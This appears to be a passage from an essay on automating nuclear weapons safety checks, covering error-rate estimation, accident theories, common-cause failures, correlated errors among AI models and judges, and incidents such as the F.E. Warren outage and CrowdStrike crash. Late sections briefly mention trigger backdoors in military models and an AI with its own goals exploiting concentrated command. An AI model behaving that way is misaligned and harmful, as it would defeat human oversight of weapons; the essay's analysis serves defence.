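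None of this gives a measured error rate for nuclear weapons work. Swain and Guttmann had little data, and they based many of their figures on judgment and on experience in other industries. Their ranges often run from a third of the estimate to three times it, and are sometimes wider. They excluded deliberate attempts to do harm, which are a serious concern with nuclear weapons. A fixed probability also fits badly when habits are changing. At Minot, the chance that a crew would skip a check presumably rose over the years as skipping became normal.

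The method is weakest for the decisions that matter most. Hellman, a Stanford engineer who has tried to estimate the risk of nuclear war, points out that a cooling pump in a power plant usually either works or has failed, whereas crises vary continuously and involve many human factors. He still thinks that even estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred can be useful. That seems right for deciding whether a risk deserves attention, but such estimates are too rough for choosing between a crew and a machine when one is supposed to be three times as reliable as the other.

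### Normal accidents or reliable organisations

Adding up errors step by step also assumes that accidents come from individual steps going wrong. The sociologist Charles Perrow rejected this in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that two properties make occasional disasters inevitable in some systems, however good the operators are. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see. *Tight coupling* means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack for stopping it. In a system with both, several small failures can combine faster than anyone can understand them. Investigators then blame the operator, even though the right action was clear only in hindsight.

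Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who worked together at Berkeley, began from the opposite observation, that some organisations do dangerous and complicated work for years with few serious accidents. They studied air traffic control, an electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. In these organisations, leaders put safety first, staff trained constantly, checks overlapped, and junior people could make decisions when they knew the most. On a carrier, even a very junior sailor who sees a danger can stop flight operations, and is not punished for a false alarm. Their work became known as *high-reliability theory*.

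Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear forces. He considered this a hard test for Perrow's theory, because nuclear forces had the money, discipline and close attention from leaders that should make an organisation highly reliable, and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. But in the archives he found many near misses that high-reliability theory would not predict.

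During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear. The guard raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm incorrectly, and it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots were already heading for the runway when an officer drove out, flashing his lights, and stopped them.

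The bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968 is another of Sagan's examples. Its mission, a safety measure of sorts, was to circle near the base's warning radar so that, if Strategic Air Command lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. Sagan points out that if the bomber had hit the base and one of its bombs had detonated, the result would have looked very much like a Soviet attack. He also found that the military learned less from such events than it could have, because officers were protecting their careers and organisations. This political argument goes beyond Perrow's two properties and fits Malmstrom well.

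The theories lead to different expectations about automation:

- Perrow's theory predicts that a machine will reduce familiar errors but add hidden connections, and will make disasters more likely if it also speeds up the process. A change that simplifies the system or adds time should help, whether or not it uses a computer.
- High-reliability theory predicts that automation will help if it gives skilled people another independent check. It will do harm if people lose their skills, their authority to stop the work or their willingness to report problems.
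- Sagan's version adds that the organisation running the machine may hide or explain away its failures, so officials should not expect the machine to improve steadily with experience.

Defending high-reliability theory against Sagan, La Porte reasonably objected that his group had described how some organisations achieve unusual reliability, and had never promised that good management could prevent every accident. The Volk Field incident can support either side, since a wrongly wired safety device caused the danger and an alert officer ended it. Sagan can answer that people should not feel confident in a system that depends on someone reaching the runway in time.

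Critics of Perrow, such as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, complain that he never gave a way to measure complexity or coupling. Without one, supporters can call a system complex and tightly coupled after it has failed. If years pass without a disaster, they can say it has not happened yet. Perrow accepted that catastrophes would be rare even in the systems he worried about, because many things have to go wrong at once. That is plausible, but such rarity makes his theory very hard to test on nuclear weapons.

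The two theories may suit different parts of nuclear work. High-reliability theory explains Minot better than Perrow's does. Moving a missile is a well-understood process, and there was plenty of time to stop the move, but the training, the careful checking and the willingness to listen to a colleague who objected had disappeared. The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 look much more like Perrow's accidents, because a test program or a single chip affected distant command posts in ways their officers could not see, and the officers had only minutes to respond.

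On that reading, a software lock on Minot's storage shelters would be consistent with both theories, as long as crews still had to look through the window. In missile warning, Perrow's theory would support NORAD's separate test computer and simpler message format over a more sophisticated machine at the centre of the system.

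## Whether automated failures are correlated

A machine with a lower error rate than a crew can still make a disaster more likely, because an error rate describes one check at one site, while nuclear safety depends on several checks, and many sites, not failing at the same time. Failures are *correlated* when they happen together more often than independent failures would. In a *common-cause failure*, one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail, as when a single chip put false missile counts on several command posts' displays in June 1980.

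### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose four checkers inspect a load of missiles and each misses 1 error in 100. If their misses are independent, all four miss the same error (1/100)⁴ of the time, or once in 100 million.

Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with the *beta-factor model*. It splits each checker's misses into a fraction β (beta), which come from a cause that affects every checker at once, and a remainder that is independent. If *p* is the chance that one checker misses an error, then

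P(all four miss) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)⁴

If *p* is 0.01 and a tenth of the misses have a shared cause (β = 0.1), the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than one in 100 million. All four checkers then miss about 1 error in 1,000, which is 100,000 times as often as if they were independent, even though each checker's own miss rate is the same. A fifth checker would hardly help, because it would shrink only the second term. Halving β would halve the risk.

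The beta factor model is crude. It assumes that a common cause makes every component in the group fail, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a page in the software company PTC's manual, when a real cause might leave one or two working. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the model to software in digital control systems. Any version needs a value for β, and no public measurement of β exists for AI checkers in a weapons storage area.

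Correlation between sites matters as well as correlation between checks. Suppose 100 missile sites each have a 1 percent chance of a serious computer failure every year. Either the failures are independent, or all the sites run one faulty program that fails everywhere at once:

| | Independent failures | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 63 percent | 1 percent |
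| Chance of ten or more failures in a year | 8 in 100 million | 1 percent |
| Chance of ten years without a failure | 4 in 100,000 | 90 percent |

Suppose each of 100 launch sites has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. If the failures are independent, there is a 63 percent chance each year that at least one site fails. If all the sites share a program that fails everywhere at once, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 fail. The shared program is much more dangerous if the failure stops a site from launching, because a country can live with losing one site a year but not with losing all 100. Independent failures are far more dangerous if they cause unauthorised launches, because even one launch may be a catastrophe. Correlation therefore does most harm where a safety plan relies on one part working when another has failed.

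The last row shows how judging a system by its record can mislead. Over a decade, the shared program would probably have no failures, while the independent sites would have about ten. An inspector comparing the two records would choose the shared program, even if the military's main worry was losing every site at once.

### One radar problem, many programs

Engineers have long hoped to prevent common-cause software failures through *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the programs vote on the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. The test used a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor.

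In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with the others. Every program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a trusted version. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 of the cases, two or more programs failed, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

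Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at the limited precision they had to use. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not attribute either mistake to the specification. The common faults they analysed all appeared in programs from both universities, so separating the programmers by 2,000 miles had not prevented them from making the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small program, and that voting could still be useful even if it was less reliable than the theory predicted.

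*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. Many had made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

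The agents' joint failures were 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students. This is weak evidence that agents are more independent than people, because one very bad program failed 10,469 times and raised the expected number of joint failures. Among programs written in the same language, joint failures were between 17 and 155 times the expected number.

Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs. Most of that reduction came from outvoting the one very bad program. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because two of their three programs were wrong on the same cases.

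The benefit of voting was also modest on a wider range of tasks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 12 models to write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

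### Different models, same wrong answers

AI models that answer questions directly also tend to fail together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors, but accurate models also made similar errors when they shared neither. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

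Measuring similarity fairly takes some care, because two good models will agree most of the time simply by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

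similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Goel and colleagues scored how similar AI models are, with zero meaning that the models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Across 130 models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. Models used as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, after allowing for accuracy. A military that used one model to write maintenance reports and a similar one to check them might therefore get a lenient checker.

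The pattern holds for models from 2026. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had models judge which of two answers was better (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026). The three strongest judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where zero means no relationship and one means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that accuracy, when one judge was wrong, a second was also wrong about 60 percent of the time.

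Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation, ρ (rho), into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation can never raise the number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. This number measures how much evidence their agreement provides and does not predict how accurate their majority will be.

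Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on the same 5.2 percent of them. Chen's best estimate from the correlations between pairs was 2.3 percent. The result rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model. But this result suggests that some problems defeat models for a reason they all share. If so, adding a 68th model would probably not help.

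A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent. Image-reading models also make correlated errors. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, found that 17 of them from eight families were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, so a large panel of models checking missile labels would provide far fewer independent checks than its size suggests.

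These studies show that AI models do not fail independently, but hardly any show that the models are more correlated than people, because most compare the models with chance. People may also make the same mistake when a question has a tempting wrong answer, as Knight and Leveson's students did on the radar problem. Kim and colleagues cite one direct comparison, by Wenger and Kenett, who found that AI models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. Creative tasks have no wrong answers, so this finding is weak evidence about errors in missile inspection.

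### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. According to the Associated Press (2010), that was one-ninth of the country's land-based missiles.

The 50 missiles belonged to one squadron with five launch centres, which send the missiles electronic queries to check their condition. Cronk, who reported the incident for the military's press service, writes that the cause appeared to be one launch centre, which had apparently sent its queries out of turn. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the resulting jam was like 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie channel. The five centres can take over for one another because they share a communications network, but this also allowed a fault in one centre to cut all five off from the missiles.

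According to DefenceTalk's *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident*, investigators suspected a faulty circuit board, and the same type of part had failed at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, said he had seen crews lose contact with a single missile "maybe three or four times" in 300 shifts. An engineer who treated such failures as independent would have concluded that losing contact with 50 missiles at once was practically impossible.

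Accounts differ on how serious the outage was. The Pentagon said it never lost command and control, and that crews could still monitor the missiles' security. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) quotes the journalist Marc Ambinder, who reported that missiles in this condition also lose some of their built-in security protocols. Nobody has suggested that any missile came closer to launching. The failure was on the "always" side of the always-never dilemma. The crews on duty diagnosed and isolated it themselves.

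### An update for millions of computers

The Warren outage involved 50 missiles and a piece of old hardware, but a modern software fault can spread much further. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a routine configuration update to Falcon, its software for protecting Windows computers from hackers, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company withdrew the update 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows devices, but many were in hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

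CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of update that was defined as having 21 inputs, although the program supplied only 20. When an update required the 21st, the program tried to read a part of memory it should not have accessed, and the whole computer crashed.

Several layers of testing had missed the mismatch:

- The 12 automated test cases used a wildcard for the 21st input, which meant that any value would do and the program never had to look for one.
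- A stress test also passed, without revealing what would happen when the program needed the 21st input.
- Earlier updates worked normally because they used the wildcard too.
- The software that checked each new update expected 21 inputs, because the faulty definition listed 21.

These were different tests, run at different times, but none compared the definition with the program. CrowdStrike also sent the update to all its customers at once, so the first computers to crash could not serve as a warning for the rest. About 99 percent of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

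The faulty update contained ordinary pattern-matching rules, which the company distinguishes from its machine-learning models, and did not involve AI. It was dangerous because millions of copies of the same program received the same file, which could happen just as easily with an AI system.

### People fail together too

An advocate of automation can object that human errors are correlated too, because people learn from the same instructors, hear the same false information and want promotion from the same commanders. A fair comparison with machines therefore can't assume that people err independently.

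Minot supports the objection. If each of its four payload checks alone missed one warhead in ten, Swain and Guttmann's rule gives an estimate of about one in 60 for all four missing the same warhead. That corresponds to a β of about 0.17, which is higher than the 0.1 in the example of the four checkers. At Malmstrom, the same career incentives led many officers to share test answers.

Both failures also had limits. The bay chief at Minot and the crew at Barksdale did not repeat their colleagues' errors, and investigators found no cheating at the other two missile bases, although they searched less thoroughly there. Errors can be highly correlated within one unit while people elsewhere have different habits or know different things. This protects the organisation only a little, since exposing the cheating at Malmstrom took two years and some luck.

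The objection therefore applies to any baseline calculated by multiplying human error rates together, but it doesn't show that human errors are as correlated as machine errors. To find out, testers could present the same dummy warheads to several crews and several copies of a machine, then count how often all the crews, or all the copies, miss the same one.

### What identical copies change

Human habits usually spread slowly. The payload checks at Minot got worse over years, which gave inspectors many chances to notice, though they mostly didn't. CrowdStrike's update crashed an average of more than 100,000 computers a minute, too fast for any inspector to step in after the first few hundred.

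Human habits also change as they spread. Minot and Barksdale had the same rules but scheduled their work and trained their aircrews differently. Copies of a program don't vary in this way, so a flaw at one site is present at every site that runs the same version. This uniformity is also useful, because testing one copy provides evidence about all of them and a correction can reach every site in an afternoon. By comparison, the Air Force needed more than a year to reform its missile force after Malmstrom.

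Deliberate attack is the strongest reason to worry about using identical copies of a model. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes how an enemy could corrupt a military model's training data, feed it misleading inputs, or tamper with it so that it behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. An attacker who finds a flaw in a model that runs at 100 sites can use it at all of them, whereas misleading 100 human crews would require deceiving or bribing many of them separately, with a risk of discovery each time. The attacker can also wait for a crisis, so a 1 percent yearly failure rate measured in peacetime couldn't be used to estimate the chance of failure during one.

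Supervisors would find correlated alarms hard to judge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, imagines Stanislav Petrov facing dozens of simultaneous, high-confidence alerts from an AI system instead of one alarm that he had time to doubt. If all the alerts came from one model reading the same satellite data, they would amount to little more than a single piece of evidence, even though they would look like dozens on a screen.

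### A chain of command with nobody to object

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, applies similar reasoning to orders. In a human military, commanders turn a broad order such as "take this island" into thousands of smaller ones, which their subordinates carry out. People nearly always obey, but they can question an order that makes no sense, act slowly on a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. They may therefore stop a corrupt or mistaken order before it reaches the weapons.

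Torges argues that automation removes these points of independent judgment one at a time. When a single pilot directs several drones, there are no human wingmen to hesitate. If another machine directs the drones, the nearest person is one level further away. Eventually a false order from the top could pass through the whole force unopposed. The danger starts well before that, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force. A hacker, an insider planning a coup, or an AI system with goals of its own could exploit that concentration of control.

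Nuclear states have long had this problem, since a handful of people control enormous force, and Torges wants to borrow their safeguards for military AI:

- *Integrity of command* means that weapons respond only to genuine orders, for example by requiring a cryptographic code.
- *Containment* limits how much of the force any one part can control, and avoids a weakness that every part shares.
- *Soundness of command* checks the order itself, by requiring a second person's consent or by allowing subordinates to refuse on narrow grounds.

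Leaders have good reasons to pay for the first two, which protect their control, but they often resist the third, which limits it. A government that automates its nuclear force could therefore install excellent codes and still have nobody in a position to object to a bad order.

Torges gives no data for this argument, and parts of it go too far. He writes that no single mistake, hack or illegal order can cause a catastrophe in today's militaries, which is hard to reconcile with his own point about the few people who control nuclear weapons. How much a person's independence matters also depends on the job. Launch crews train to carry out a valid order exactly, so replacing them might remove less independent judgment than one would expect. Replacing warning officers could remove much more, because their job is to doubt what they see, as the Pentagon duty officer did in October 1979.

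### Keeping failures apart

Using different models, the most obvious remedy, helps only partly, as the programming experiments showed, and buying them from several companies may add little. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, strong models from different companies were about as correlated as strong models from the same one. Adding five weaker models to six strong ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger group's majority was right only 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the best three models. Using different models also can't correct a bad specification. If the instructions describe an enemy missile so broadly that a friendly aircraft fits, as the Patriot's did in 2003, every model that follows them may make the same error.

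Writing several versions of a program costs several times as much as writing one, which used to rule out this remedy for most purposes. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made the extra versions much cheaper to write. The models have not reduced the cost of testing, securing and maintaining those versions by as much. For example, if one custody system needs 3,000 trials without a failure before anyone should trust it, three different systems need 9,000 in total.

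Accuracy also depends on how the answers are combined. Bugaud first reduced the answers from each model family to one, then took a vote across families, so a large family could not outvote the rest. On questions that the best model got right but ordinary voting always got wrong, this raised accuracy from zero to about 20 percent.

Another method is to stop whenever the systems disagree. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals in Gothenburg that turned red whenever two separately written programs gave different results. Such a system acts on a wrong answer only when every program is wrong, and at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions about Colombian law. But it also makes many needless stops. That may be acceptable at a storage shelter in peacetime, but attack warning has no safe default comparable to stopping a train.

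Using different types of sensors can make failures less correlated than using different models can, because the sensors rely on different physical effects. This is the principle behind dual phenomenology in missile warning. For example, a camera that reads missile labels may fail in bright glare, which does not affect a radiation detector. Extra sensors cost money, however, and in missile warning it takes time to wait for the second one. The benefit can also be lost if a single AI model combines the data from both sensors, because a flaw in that model affects both.

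Staged updates limit how far a new fault can spread. CrowdStrike now releases each update to a small group first, then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong, and it lets customers choose when to receive updates. Staging would very probably have contained the July 2024 crash, because the fault appeared almost immediately. However, it delays urgent security fixes at the sites that update later, and it is much less useful for faults that show up only in rare conditions. A warning program that would misread a real attack could run at the first site for ten years without revealing the problem, and then be installed at all the others.

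A human check can help if people make different errors from the machine, which depends on how the two work together. Suppose a machine misses 1 warhead in 1,000 and a person working separately misses 1 in 10. If their errors are independent, they both miss the same warhead about 1 time in 10,000. If the person accepts the machine's answer half the time, that rises to about 1 in 1,800, more than five times as often. The person should therefore look through the missile's window and write down the result before seeing the machine's answer. This takes as long as the old check did, so the military would pay for the machine without saving any of the crew's time.
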